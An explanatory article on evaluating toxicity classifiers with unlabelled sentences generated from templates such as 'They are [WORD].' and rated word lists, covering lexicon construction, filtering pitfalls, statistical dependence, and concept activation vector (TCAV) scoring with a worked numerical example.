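# Testing Text Classifiers with Unlabelled Concept Examples Made from Templates and Word Lists

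## What is a concept example, and why generate it instead of collecting it?

A text classifier is a program that scores a text on each of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "toxic". A concept example is a text that a tester uses as an example of some property, such as negative sentiment, to find out how a classifier's scores depend on that property. Testers can collect these texts from things people have written, or generate them by putting words from a list into a short sentence frame such as "They are [WORD]." Researchers at the National Research Council Canada developed the generating approach for toxicity classifiers in 2022 and 2023. The generated sentences are unusual test material because most of them have no correct answer.

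### Inside a toxicity classifier

Toxicity classifiers identify abusive comments when there are too many comments for people to read. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report a peak load of 500 million requests a day and find 241 papers that use or study the service. Some of those papers use it to measure hostility online, and others use it to filter language models' training text or score their output. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and large language models are taking over much of the work.

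A toxicity classifier learns from labels that people supply. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or non-toxic, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Training adjusts the classifier so that its scores match these labels as closely as possible.

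*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) uses generated sentences to test a larger classifier of the same general kind. This classifier builds on the language model RoBERTa and was trained on more than 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. It has labels for overall toxicity and for particular kinds of toxicity, including insult, threat and identity attack.

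Such a classifier first turns the whole input into a representation, a vector of several hundred numbers. Its last layers use that vector to compute one raw score per label, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts each logit z into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of about −4.6 gives 0.01.

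In a small demonstration by Nejadgholi and colleagues, the classifier's toxicity probability for "I saw these people." is 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raises it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." instead leaves it at 0.01. In logits, the unkind sentence raises the score from about −4.6 to about 0.2.

The result from a single pair of adjectives could be a fluke, so the tester wants many words that share a property. That property is the concept, something a person can name and illustrate with examples. Negative sentiment is a concept, though the classifier has no label for it. The classifier may still have learned something that works like sentiment, because hostile comments are full of negative words. Nejadgholi and colleagues distinguish the concept, which a human defines through examples, from the feature the network has learned, and they assume that the two are close.

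To generate examples of the concept, the tester needs a template and a lexicon. The template is a fixed sentence with an empty slot, here "They are [WORD]." The lexicon is a word list, often with a human rating for each word. The one used here rates 20,000 English words on how negative or positive they are, among other things. Filling the slot with each word that people rated as negative produces sentences such as "They are terrible." Because people have already rated the words, the tester knows which concept each sentence shows.

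### A sentence with no correct answer

A tester can't tell whether "They are terrible." is toxic, because the sentence leaves open who or what "they" are. Nejadgholi and colleagues give three examples. The sentence is toxic after "These people are immigrants." and harmless after "I don't like these computers." After "I don't like these singers.", the label depends on the definition of toxicity being used. They conclude that nobody can label such a minimal sentence for toxicity without more context.

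Most ways of checking a classifier stop working at this point because they need correct labels. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The usual fairness measures compare error rates between groups, for instance how often the classifier flags harmless comments that mention Muslims and how often it flags harmless ones that mention Christians.

A tester could ask people to judge the bare sentence "They are terrible.", but their verdicts would mostly reflect guesses about who was meant. Raters do routinely judge texts in isolation. The crowd raters behind Civil Comments, for example, saw each comment without the one it replied to (Yue, 2026, *"You" Is Not Toxic*).

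Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, take the argument much further. They argue that no string of words is toxic in itself. In their view, toxicity arises when an audience, in some context, perceives an utterance as breaking a norm and feels stress because of it, so the same slur can be an insult, a sign of solidarity or a quotation in an academic paper. They note that annotators disagree even about "I don't like you". If they are right, the labels on ordinary comments are unreliable too. The case for unlabelled sentences does not depend on so strong a claim, because a sentence like "They are terrible.", unlike most real comments, contains no clue to its target.

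Examples made from templates can also have labels. Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, from templates such as "I am [IDENTITY]" and "I hate all [IDENTITY]". They wrote each template so that its label would hold whatever identity term filled the slot, which let them compute error rates for every term. "They are [WORD]." produces unlabelled examples because it has too little context to determine a label.

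The distinction between labelled and unlabelled examples is less clear when the sentence names a group. In a later study, *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) put the names of protected groups and 368 words for anger and disgust into the frame "[GROUP] are [WORD]" and treated the resulting sentences as unlabelled. Yet HateCheck, a labelled suite of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, contains the same frame with "disgusting" in the slot and labels it hateful, which few would dispute. With "infuriated" in the slot, the sentence is not an insult. Some of these sentences could therefore have labels, which would vary with the word used. "Unlabelled" here means only that the test doesn't use labels, not that the sentences couldn't have them.

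A tester can still study how the classifier responds. Negative sentiment is a reasonable signal of toxicity, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. "Muslims are grieving" is negative but not abusive, and "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult phrased as a compliment. A tester can therefore form expectations about a whole set of sentences without being able to grade any one of them. Adding negative sentences to a neutral text should tend to raise the toxicity score, while adding positive ones should leave it unchanged. The pattern should be much the same whichever group the sentences are about.

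The tester can check this by watching the scores, as in the demonstration with "terrible" and "wonderful". Alternatively, the tester can use the network's internal representations of many concept examples to find a direction that stands for the concept.

Checking a classifier against expectations is a weaker test than checking it against correct labels. Nejadgholi and colleagues restrict their 2022 method to cases where the tester knows beforehand which sensitivities to expect, and they warn that a classifier that meets those expectations may still be unfair.

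### Why generate the sentences

Labelled comments are expensive, and the ones a tester most needs are often scarce. Dixon and colleagues wanted more harmless comments containing words like "gay", because their classifier had learned to treat such words as toxic. They judged that collecting and labelling more from the same source could be prohibitively expensive or even impossible, since the rarity of these comments had caused the problem. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had Jigsaw's resources for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Crowd raters labelled 1.8 million comments for toxicity and 450,000 of those for the identities they mention, but only 2,499 mentioned transgender people.

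By contrast, a template and a lexicon can produce hundreds of sentences almost at once. People still had to rate the words in the lexicon, but they only had to do it once, and every later tester can reuse the ratings for a new concept test or a new classifier.

Labelling costs matter less than they did in 2022, because a language model can label a million comments cheaply, but its labels can be wrong. Yue compared Claude Haiku's labels with those of crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Labels with such errors are a poor basis for testing another classifier,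 particularly if the test concerns wording, and labels that people have checked still cost money.

Even with unlimited money, collected examples would contain unwanted attributes alongside the intended concept. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, tested whether image classifiers for occupations and sports relied on gender. They represented "men" and "women" by 100 pictures each from Google image searches. A picture of a man also shows his clothes, surroundings, age and ethnicity, so each concept was really "a bag of concepts". Most of the people pictured were white, so the test measured race and gender together, which inflated the gender concepts' scores for volleyball players. Tong and Kagal remark that such a slant is hard to detect unless someone has labelled the pictures in detail.

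Collected text has the same problem. A tweet that expresses negative sentiment also has a topic and a target, and may contain a swear word. The classifier in the 2022 study reacts strongly to profanity, which is over-represented in its training data, so a "negative sentiment" concept made from angry tweets might largely measure swearing. Nejadgholi and colleagues chose their three-word frame to avoid this problem, for which they cite Tong and Kagal. Almost all the meaning in the frame comes from the adjective, though no template can remove the adjective's own associations.

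Generation also lets the tester vary one thing at a time. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" changes only the sentiment, and replacing "They" with "Immigrants" changes only the subject. Pairs of sentences that differ by a single word hardly ever turn up in real comments. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) uses pairs of the form "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry", so a difference between the two scores can only come from the word that differs.

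The same control makes it possible to check whether the frame itself affects the classifier. If the words "They are" were enough to trigger it, neutral adjectives in the frame would trigger it too. In the 2022 study, neutral and positive adjectives in this frame produced no sensitivity for any label.

### Where the method came from

By 2018, researchers were using fill-in templates to compare the outputs of classifiers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven templates, generated 8,640 sentences from them, and ran the sentences through 219 systems that predict the strength of an emotion in a text. The sentences had no labels giving the correct intensity, and comparing the systems' predictions for pairs of sentences did not require them.

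Testing for concepts inside a network began separately, with images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) asked how much a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes. The tester collects pictures of striped things, in some experiments as few as 30 from a search engine, along with random pictures for contrast. Comparing the network's internal activity on the two sets gives a direction for "striped", and the tester measures whether a small step in that direction raises the logit for "zebra". The tester can use any concept they can find pictures of, even if it played no part in the network's training. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, list the need to prepare concept sets as a drawback of the original procedure.

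It is much less obvious what a text example of a concept should look like than what a picture of stripes looks like. In April 2022, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko extended the procedure to abuse classifiers in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*. They defined their concepts, such as anti-Asian racism during the COVID-19 pandemic, by small sets of hand-picked tweets, partly because separate labelled test sets for open and veiled abuse would have cost too much. *Towards Procedural Fairness* followed in October, with what its authors believed to be the first concepts defined by short text templates. Kiritchenko co-wrote this paper too, and had also worked on the 2018 templates. The 2023 study proposed generating sentences when a tester has a lexicon for the concept but no labelled test set.

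Generated sentences are clean because they are so unlike what people write, but this also means they may misrepresent how a classifier treats real comments. Borkan and colleagues saw this risk in synthetic test sets in 2019. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) made it harder to dismiss by showing in experiments that bias measurements shifted with small rewordings of a template.

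## How do a template and a word list become a set of sentences?

To generate concept examples, a tester goes through seven steps:

1. Name the concept narrowly enough to decide whether a given word belongs to it.
2. Choose a lexicon in which people have rated words for that property.
3. Filter the words. Keep the part of speech that fits the slot, set a cut-off on the rating, and drop words that can't describe the intended subject.
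4. Write a frame that adds as little meaning as possible to the word.
5. Fill the slots with every combination of subject and word.
6. Read the sentences and remove any that are ungrammatical or don't mean what the rating suggests.
7. Build the control sets in the same frame, for instance from neutral words, so that they differ from the concept examples only in the concept.

The two toxicity studies by Nejadgholi and colleagues follow most of this procedure, although neither paper mentions a read-through of the finished sentences.

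### How people rated the words

Both studies took their words from lexicons that Saif Mohammad, also at the National Research Council Canada, built by crowdsourcing. The 2022 study used his ratings of valence, which is how positive or negative a word is. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, collected these ratings with best-worst scaling. Raters see four words and pick the one they associate most with happiness, pleasure or satisfaction, and the one they associate least. He used this method instead of asking for a number from 1 to 9 because people use number scales inconsistently. Different raters give the same word different numbers, the same rater gives it different numbers on different days, and many raters favour one part of the scale.

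*Word Affect Intensities* (Mohammad, 2017) gives an example from a similar exercise on anger, with the words "tree", "grrr", "boiling" and "vexed". The expected answers are "boiling" for most anger and "tree" for least. These two answers settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only "grrr" and "vexed" undecided.

For valence, 1,020 people judged 40,014 sets of four words. Each of the 20,007 words appeared in eight sets, and at least six people judged each set, so a word's score is based on about 48 judgments. The score is the share of judgments that picked the word as most positive, minus the share that picked it as least positive. If raters picked a word as most positive 30 times out of 48 and as least positive 6 times, its score is (30 − 6)/48 = 0.5. Mohammad then rescaled the scores from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, which would change this word's score to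 0.75. On the new scale, "love" and "happy" scored 1, and "toxic" scored 0.008. Scores calculated separately from two random halves of the judgments had an average correlation of 0.95.

A word can score in the middle of the scale either because raters rarely pick it or because they pick it as most positive about as often as least positive. A tester's "neutral" control words may therefore include some that people disagree about.

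The 2023 study used the emotion intensity lexicon, for which raters compared words on one emotion at a time, with 32 judgments per word. The candidate words already had some link to the emotion, either because they came from an older emotion lexicon or because they tended to occur in tweets with a hashtag such as #angry. A score of 0.5 for anger means that, among words with some link to anger, raters picked the word as angriest as often as they picked it as least angry. It doesn't mean half the maximum amount of anger. In the 2017 version, which had roughly 1,500 anger words, 0.5 falls near the middle of the list, between "unleash" (0.515) and "suspicious" (0.484). The current version dates from March 2020 and has close to 10,000 entries for eight emotions. Mohammad (2020), in *The NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon (NRC-EIL)*, warns that some words don't mainly convey the emotion they are listed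 under, and some even convey its opposite. They were included because they often occur near words that do convey it.

In March 2025, *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) added about 25,000 words and 10,000 phrases to the valence lexicon, bringing the total to 55,001 entries. Raters placed each new term on a seven-point scale from "very negative feelings" (−3) to "very positive feelings" (3), and the term's score is their average, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The new ratings are very reliable, with a split-half correlation of 0.99, but the lexicon now mixes them with older scores that came from a different method, best-worst scaling.

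The mixture matters once a tester sets a cut-off. The 2022 study counted a word as "very positive" if it scored at least 0.75 on the scale from −1 to 1. An old word reaches 0.75 if, for example, raters picked it as most positive in 36 of 48 judgments and never as least positive. A new word needs an average rating of 2.25, which it passes if three of nine raters choose "very positive" and the other six choose "moderately positive". Words that reach 0.75 in these two ways may not be equally positive. Anyone repeating the 2022 study should use version 1, which is still available for download from Mohammad (2018), *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*. Version 1 scores run from 0 to 1, so the study's "very negative" band (−0.75 or lower) corresponds to 0.125 or lower.

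### Two published recipes

For the 2022 study, Nejadgholi and colleagues started with the single words in the valence lexicon that are mostly adjectives in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English from the late twentieth century. They sorted these by frequency in the corpus and picked out by hand the most frequent ones that can describe people, until they had 100 in each of five bands:

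| Band | Valence, from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Very negative | −0.75 or lower |
| Negative | between −0.75 and −0.25 |
| Neutral | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| Positive | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Very positive | 0.75 or higher |

Sorting by frequency favours words that probably appeared often in the classifier's training data. Each band has the same number of words, so no band's result is based on a larger sample than another's. The hand-picking depends on the researchers' judgment, but they got similar results with the full lexicon, so their choices probably don't explain the findings.

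They put these 500 adjectives into "They are [WORD]." and then replaced "They" with seven protected groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, and with two baselines, "These people" and "These things". Including "They", the ten subjects give 5,000 sentences. The adjectives are in the list because they can describe people, so some sentences in the "These things" baseline must be as odd as "These things are jealous." If the classifier doesn't react to those sentences, one reason may be that they make little sense.

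The 2023 method relies more on software. Nejadgholi and colleagues took the disgust and anger words from the emotion intensity lexicon and used NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing text, to keep only adjectives, past-tense verbs and past participles. They then dropped every word with an intensity below 0.5 and put the rest into the template "[GROUP] are [WORD]." with the same seven groups. For a second experiment, they filtered the words for disgust, anger, sadness and fear separately and used the template "They are [WORD]."

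The paper gives the number of disgust and anger words as 368 in one place and 386 in another, presumably because two digits were swapped, and the text doesn't show which is right. Combining every word with each of the seven groups would give 2,576 sentences from 368 words or 2,702 from 386. But the paper also gives 386 as the number of concept examples, so it isn't clear that the study used every combination. This matters more than the discrepancy in the word count, because the set could have 386 sentences or about seven times as many.

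The words must be filtered by part of speech because the lexicon contains many nouns. Without the filter, "brutality", which has one of the highest anger scores, would produce "They are brutality." The filter still lets some errors through. Most English verbs have the same form for the past tense and the past participle, so "infuriated" fits the template either way. Irregular verbs often have two different forms, and a filter that admits past-tense forms could produce "They are forsook." Software that identifies parts of speech also relies on neighbouring words, which a word list doesn't provide.

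### Feelings, judgments and mistreatment

A grammatical sentence can still be a poor example of the concept. "They are furious," "They are vile" and "They are oppressed" could all count as negative emotion, but the first describes what some people feel, the second passes judgment on them, and the third describes what other people do to them. Nejadgholi and colleagues use "They are oppressed" as an example of negative words in a harmless sentence.

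The lexicon puts such words under one heading. Nejadgholi and colleagues also wrote some labelled test sentences with words from it, and these show how much the words can differ. Under anger, "abhorrent" appears in an abusive sentence and "infuriated" in a harmless one. Under fear, the abusive sentence uses "scary", which describes people who frighten others, and the harmless one uses "threatened", which describes people who have reason to be frightened. The raters had no reason to separate such cases, because their instructions for anger allowed both words that express it, such as "furious", and words only associated with it, such as "corruption".

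The 2023 study tests whether classifiers rely too heavily on negative emotion. But a classifier's reaction to the whole list might come mostly from words like "abhorrent", which are insults when applied to a group of people. Reacting to insults is much closer to what the classifier should do. A tester can find out which words cause the reaction by sorting them into feelings, judgments and mistreatment before filling the slot, and measuring each set separately.

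Valence ratings have the same weakness. The instructions for the 2025 ratings define negative feelings broadly enough to include both inferiority and sickness, so "They are ill" and "They are worthless" could both serve as examples of negative sentiment, although only the second is an insult.

### Words that change meaning in the slot

Many words have several senses, and a word's rating may be for a different sense from the one a reader would see in the sentence. The anger raters were told to judge "mad" by its angry sense and ignore the sense of mentally unstable. In "They are mad", either sense is possible, and the second is an insult. The instructions gave "boiling" as the model answer for most anger, but "They are boiling" is more likely to be about the weather. The 2025 valence raters were told instead to go by a word's predominant sense, so a tester who combines the two lexicons may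 have ratings for two different senses of the same word. A reader can't tell from the bare frame which sense applies, for the same reason that they can't tell whether the sentence is toxic.

The subject can also change how positive or negative a word is. "Rich" is presumably a pleasant word on its own, but "Jews are rich" repeats an antisemitic stereotype. Mohammad advises against drawing conclusions about a single sentence from the ratings of its words, and recommends comparisons over large amounts of text. Concept tests follow that advice in part, since they average over many words. Averaging reduces haphazard errors, but it doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction, as they might be when many of the words match a stereotype about the group in the sentence.

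"Immigrants", "migrants" and "expats" can refer to the same people, but the choice of name itself conveys an attitude, an effect the 2022 study notes it didn't analyse. Comparing "Immigrants are [WORD]" with "Women are [WORD]" therefore compares two names as well as two groups. Testing several names for each group would show how much the results depend on the name.

Sometimes a lexicon contains prejudiced labels. The older NRC Emotion Lexicon, which supplied many of the candidate words for the intensity ratings, linked "lesbian" with disgust and sadness. The *NRC Emotion Lexicon* entry in ISLRN, a catalogue of language resources, describes a revised edition made after many such labels were found, including anger for "stone". A cut-off at 0.5 may remove these words, but a tester should still search the filtered list for names of groups. If "lesbian" filled the slot as a disgust word, the test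 would count a mention of lesbians as an expression of disgust.

### Frames that are supposed to mean nothing

Simple frames like "They are [WORD]." predate the toxicity studies. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended a test for single words to sentence encoders, which are models that turn a whole sentence into a vector. The original test measures, for example, whether the vectors for European American names are closer to those for pleasant words than the vectors for African American names are. To get sentences, they put each word into frames such as "This is [WORD].", "[WORD] is here." and "[WORD] are things."

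They called these frames "semantically bleached". The frames consist largely of words like "this", "that" and "there", which refer to something without describing it. They were meant to remove the influence of context. If a name appeared mostly in sports reports in an encoder's training data, for example, a frame that resembled a sports report could bring in associations that have little to do with the name. For contrast, they also tested frames that carry a lot of meaning, such as "[NAME] is an engineer with superior technical skills."

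Even bleached frames must be adjusted to fit each word's grammar. May and colleagues changed articles ("a caress" but "an abuse") and added plural forms. They got fourteen sentences from "caress", including "This is a caress." and "Caresses are things." "Freedom" yields fewer because it has no plural in ordinary use, and an adjective such as "soft" fits only three frames: "This is soft.", "That is soft." and "They are soft." Words that fit more frames therefore count for more in an average over all the sentences, unless the tester averages within each word first.

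These findings made May and colleagues doubt that the frames carried as little meaning as they had hoped. With some encoders, closely related tests gave very different results. For BERT, the association between gender and maths versus art was significant (p = 0.00001), but the one between gender and science versus art was not (p = 0.14). They suggest that the encoders may respond to small differences in how common the frames are and in how they combine with the inserted words, or that the study's measure of similarity between vectors may not suit these models.

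*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) checked the frames more directly by comparing readings of the same gender bias from nine bleached frames. The readings correlated very weakly with one another, and some correlations were negative, whereas frames that add no meaning should give similar readings. According to the paper, there is also no agreed way to measure how much meaning a frame carries. An expression like "this is" may look empty to a person but still carry meaning for a network that has learned from millions of sentences containing it.

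A tester should therefore assume that the frame has some effect and use controls to measure it. The 2022 study did this well for some of its sets, putting neutral adjectives, profanities and a deliberately incoherent mix of very negative and very positive words into "They are [WORD]." But its other incoherent set consisted of random tweets, which the 2023 study also used for comparison. Tweets differ from "They are terrible." in length, topic and punctuation as well as sentiment, so a contrast between the two could partly reflect the form of the sentences. Random adjectives in the same frame would be a closer match.

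### How many sentences, and how many observations?

Each frame is filled with every combination of group and word, so three frames, seven groups and 368 words produce 3 × 7 × 368 = 7,728 sentences. Each word occurs in 21 of these sentences, so they are not independent observations. If a classifier has learned to treat "vile" as toxic, all 21 sentences with "vile" will tend to get high scores, and the other 20 will add little information to the first.

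A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose n sentences are in clusters of m, one cluster per word, and the scores within a cluster have an average correlation of ρ. The effective number of independent observations is then n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.8, the 7,728 sentences are equivalent to 7,728 / 17, or about 455, independent observations. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 368, the number of words.

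Even that count is too high, because the words overlap in meaning too. "Furious" and "infuriated" are hardly two separate pieces of evidence. The relevant count also depends on the claim. A claim about how the classifier treats different wordings rests on three frames, and a claim about protected groups in general rests on seven groups, however many words the tester adds.

Repetition seems to have affected the results of May and colleagues. Their bleached sentences tended to produce more statistically significant associations than single words did, but smaller ones. In a test of whether men's names are closer than women's names to words for competence, one encoder showed an effect of 1.62 with single words and 0.79 with sentences, but only the smaller effect remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. This encoder averages the vectors of the words in a sentence, so the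 frames could add no new information about the names. The stronger significance presumably came from counting each name several times.

To avoid this, a tester can average each word's scores over all frames and groups, and then treat the words as the observations. To compare two groups, the tester can take the difference between the groups' scores for each word and average those differences. Both calculations measure only how much the result depends on chance within this list, and a different list may give a different answer.

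## How do unlabelled sentences measure a concept inside the network?

If a classifier's representations of many negative sentences have something in common, a tester can treat what they share as a direction and check whether a small step in that direction raises the toxicity logit. Kim and colleagues, who developed the method for images, called this direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and the method testing with CAVs (TCAV).

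### From sentences to a score

Both toxicity studies by Nejadgholi and colleagues follow the same five steps:

1. Run the concept examples through the network and record their representations. RoBERTa puts a special marker at the start of every text, and the vector it computes for this marker stands for the whole text.
2. Form a CAV from a random subset of these representations.
3. Run a set of unrelated texts through the network and calculate, at each one, the slope of the label's logit along the CAV.
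4. Summarise the slopes in a single score.
5. Repeat this with other subsets, and compare the scores with those of a random concept.

To define the slope, let r(x) be the representation of a text x, and let h be the function that the network's last layers use to turn a representation into the logit for one label. The slope at x along a CAV v is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(r(x) + εv) − h(r(x))] / ε = ∇h(r(x)) · v

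The gradient, ∇h, lists how fast the logit rises as each number in the representation increases. The slope is the sum of each entry of the gradient multiplied by the matching entry of v. The step happens inside the network, so the tester can move the representation of a text such as "I missed the bus again" towards negative sentiment without rewriting the text.

The toxicity studies took the slopes at unrelated texts, which were random tweets (1,000 in 2022 and 2,000 in 2023). Kim and colleagues instead took them at inputs from the class under test, so they measured how stripes affected the "zebra" logit for pictures of zebras. With random tweets, the test measures whether more negative sentiment would push an ordinary text towards the toxic label, and the tester doesn't need a collection of toxic comments.

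Two scores summarise the slopes:

TCAV score = (number of inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of all inputs)

Magnitude score = (sum of S(x) over the inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of all inputs)

Suppose the slopes at five inputs are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The TCAV score is 3/5 = 0.6, and the magnitude score is 0.8/5 = 0.16. If the three positive slopes were ten times as steep, the TCAV score would still be 0.6, but the magnitude score would be 1.6. Nejadgholi and colleagues added the magnitude score in 2023 to measure how strongly a concept affects a label, since a logit can rise at almost every input but only by a small amount.

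One weakness of the magnitude score is that it depends on the length of v. Doubling v doubles every slope but changes no signs, so the TCAV score stays the same. Kim and colleagues scaled their CAVs to length 1, but the 2023 formulas do not. Even with equal lengths, one classifier's representations may be more spread out than another's, so moving the same distance along v is a large change in one network and a small one in the other. These differences in scale matter most when comparing classifiers, which is the only use Nejadgholi and colleagues advise for the scores. Measuring a random concept in each classifier gives a rough idea of that classifier's scale.

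### Repeated subsets and a baseline

A few unusual words in the examples could determine the direction of a single CAV. In 2022, Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore formed 100 CAVs per concept, each from 50 randomly chosen examples, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the 100 scores. In 2023, they formed each CAV from 50 concept examples and 200 random tweets.

The standard deviation across these repetitions shows only how much the score depends on which words from the list are in the subset. Each sentiment band in the 2022 study had 100 adjectives, so two subsets of 50 share 25 words on average.

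The tester also needs to know what score a meaningless concept would get. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 CAVs for a concept, each against a different batch of random pictures, and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. A t-test compares the distance between averages with the scatter of the scores. They compared the average with 0.5 because that is the score expected by chance from a random direction, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) explain in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*.

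The toxicity studies instead measure a baseline. They form CAVs from random tweets and compare their scores with those of the concept CAVs. This is safer because the chance level depends on the classifier and on how the tester forms the CAV. Random tweets scored 0 for every label in the 2022 study, but random concepts averaged between 0.5 and 0.7 in the 2023 study, which used different classifiers and a different kind of CAV. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) also takes its baseline from CAVs trained on random examples.

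The t-test treats each CAV as an independent observation, but the CAVs come from overlapping subsets and the tester chooses how many to form. With enough CAVs, even a tiny difference becomes significant. A significant result therefore means only that the difference is unlikely to be an accident of subsampling. The tester still has to check whether it is large enough to matter.

### Average, boundary or difference

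The simplest CAV is the plain average of the concept examples' representations, which Nejadgholi and colleagues used in 2022:

v = average of r(concept examples)

Kim and colleagues and the 2023 toxicity study both train a linear classifier to separate the representations of concept examples from those of random examples. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to it that points to the concept's side.

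A third option is to subtract one average from the other:

v = average of r(concept examples) − average of r(comparison texts)

This is much faster than training a classifier, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for forming stable CAVs.

The boundary normal and the difference of averages can point in different directions, because the direction that best separates two groups isn't always the line from one average to the other. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, built a small example with two-number representations. The model's output depended only on the first number minus the second, and the concept raised both numbers equally, so the true slope was 0. They then added noise unrelated to the concept and varied its direction. The difference of averages gave the correct slope of 0 throughout, but the slope along the boundary normal changed with the direction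 of the noise. Tilting the boundary reduced the effect of the noise and helped the linear classifier separate the groups, but it also turned the CAV away from the concept.

Pahde and colleagues found the same trade-off in real image networks. They made pairs of pictures with and without an added feature, such as a timestamp, so they knew which way the feature moved the representation. In one network, the difference of averages was closer to this true direction than the boundary's direction was, at all 13 convolutional layers in all three datasets, although the boundary was better at detecting whether a picture had the feature. Finding the right direction matters more than detection for measuring a slope. This evidence comes from images, but templates make the same check easy for text because they can produce similar pairs, such as "They are terrible." and a neutral sentence in the same frame.

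### The frame gets into the vector too

Neither toxicity study determines what its CAVs contain besides the concept. The model below is a simplified derivation with invented numbers, not a published result. It shows why the choice of comparison texts matters.

Suppose the representation of "They are terrible." is the sum of a part shared by all texts, a part due to the frame "They are [WORD].", a part due to the concept, and a part specific to the word "terrible". The word-specific parts mostly average out over many words.

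Research on language models provides good evidence for the shared part. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, found that the average internal vector in several models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2, is offset from zero in a consistent direction. They averaged GPT-2 XL's vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up the words closest to each average. All three averages gave the same top five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Subtracting the average for general text revealed differences between genres that the shared part had hidden, with the fantasy stories now giving words like "enchanted" and the sports stories words like "victorious". They cite similar offsets in BERT, which RoBERTa closely resembles, but they didn't measure how large the offset is in a toxicity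 classifier.

In the model, each representation has three coordinates, one each for the shared part, the frame and the concept. The gradient of the toxicity logit is (−0.5, 0.2, 1.0), so the logit falls along the shared part, rises slightly with the frame and rises steeply with negative sentiment. Negative sentences are at (1, 1, 0.6), neutral sentences in the same frame at (1, 1, 0), and random tweets at (1, 0, 0). With a plain average, the slope for the negative sentences is

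(−0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 1) + (1.0 × 0.6) = 0.3

The table gives the slopes for all three kinds of CAV.

| CAV | Parts that remain | Slope, negative words | Slope, neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Shared, frame, concept | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Average minus random tweets | Frame, concept | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average minus neutral sentences in the same frame | Concept | 0.6 | 0 |

Subtracting the tweets removes the shared part but leaves the frame, so even neutral sentences have a positive slope of 0.2. If the gradient is the same at every input, their TCAV score is 1, and the tester would wrongly conclude that neutral words make a text more toxic. Subtracting neutral sentences in the same frame also removes the frame, leaving a slope of 0.6 that is due to the concept alone.

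The plain average seems to give the right answer here, with a positive slope for negative words and a negative one for neutral words, only because the shared part happens to lower the logit. The concept therefore has to contribute more than 0.3 before the slope becomes positive. A milder concept at (1, 1, 0.2) has a slope of −0.1 and a score of 0, although the concept itself raises the logit. If the gradient along the shared part were 0.5 instead of −0.5, the neutral sentences would have a slope of 0.7, and almost any set of texts would seem to make the classifier more likely to predict toxicity.

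A negative slope along the shared part could explain why random tweets scored 0 in the 2022 study. Most random tweets are presumably harmless, so their average representation is typical of a harmless text, and moving further in that direction should lower the logits for toxicity and its subtypes. This is only a guess, because the study doesn't report the slopes.

A boundary between template sentences and random tweets has the same problem as subtracting the tweets, and may be worse. All the template sentences contain the same frame and hardly any tweets do, so a linear classifier can separate the two sets by the frame alone. When two groups have the same spread, a standard way to find the normal to the best boundary is to divide each coordinate of the difference between their averages by the variance within the groups. Suppose this variance is 0.1 for the frame and 0.3 for the concept, which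 differs more from sentence to sentence. The difference between negative sentences and tweets is (0, 1, 0.6), so the normal points along (0, 1/0.1, 0.6/0.3) = (0, 10, 2). The frame then contributes 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the slope and the concept contributes 2 × 1.0 = 2, so the frame accounts for half the slope, compared with a quarter for the simple difference of averages.

The "relative CAVs" of Kim and colleagues are a precedent for subtracting neutral sentences. They separate one concept from related concepts, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random pictures. A tester could likewise separate negative words from neutral ones within the same frame.

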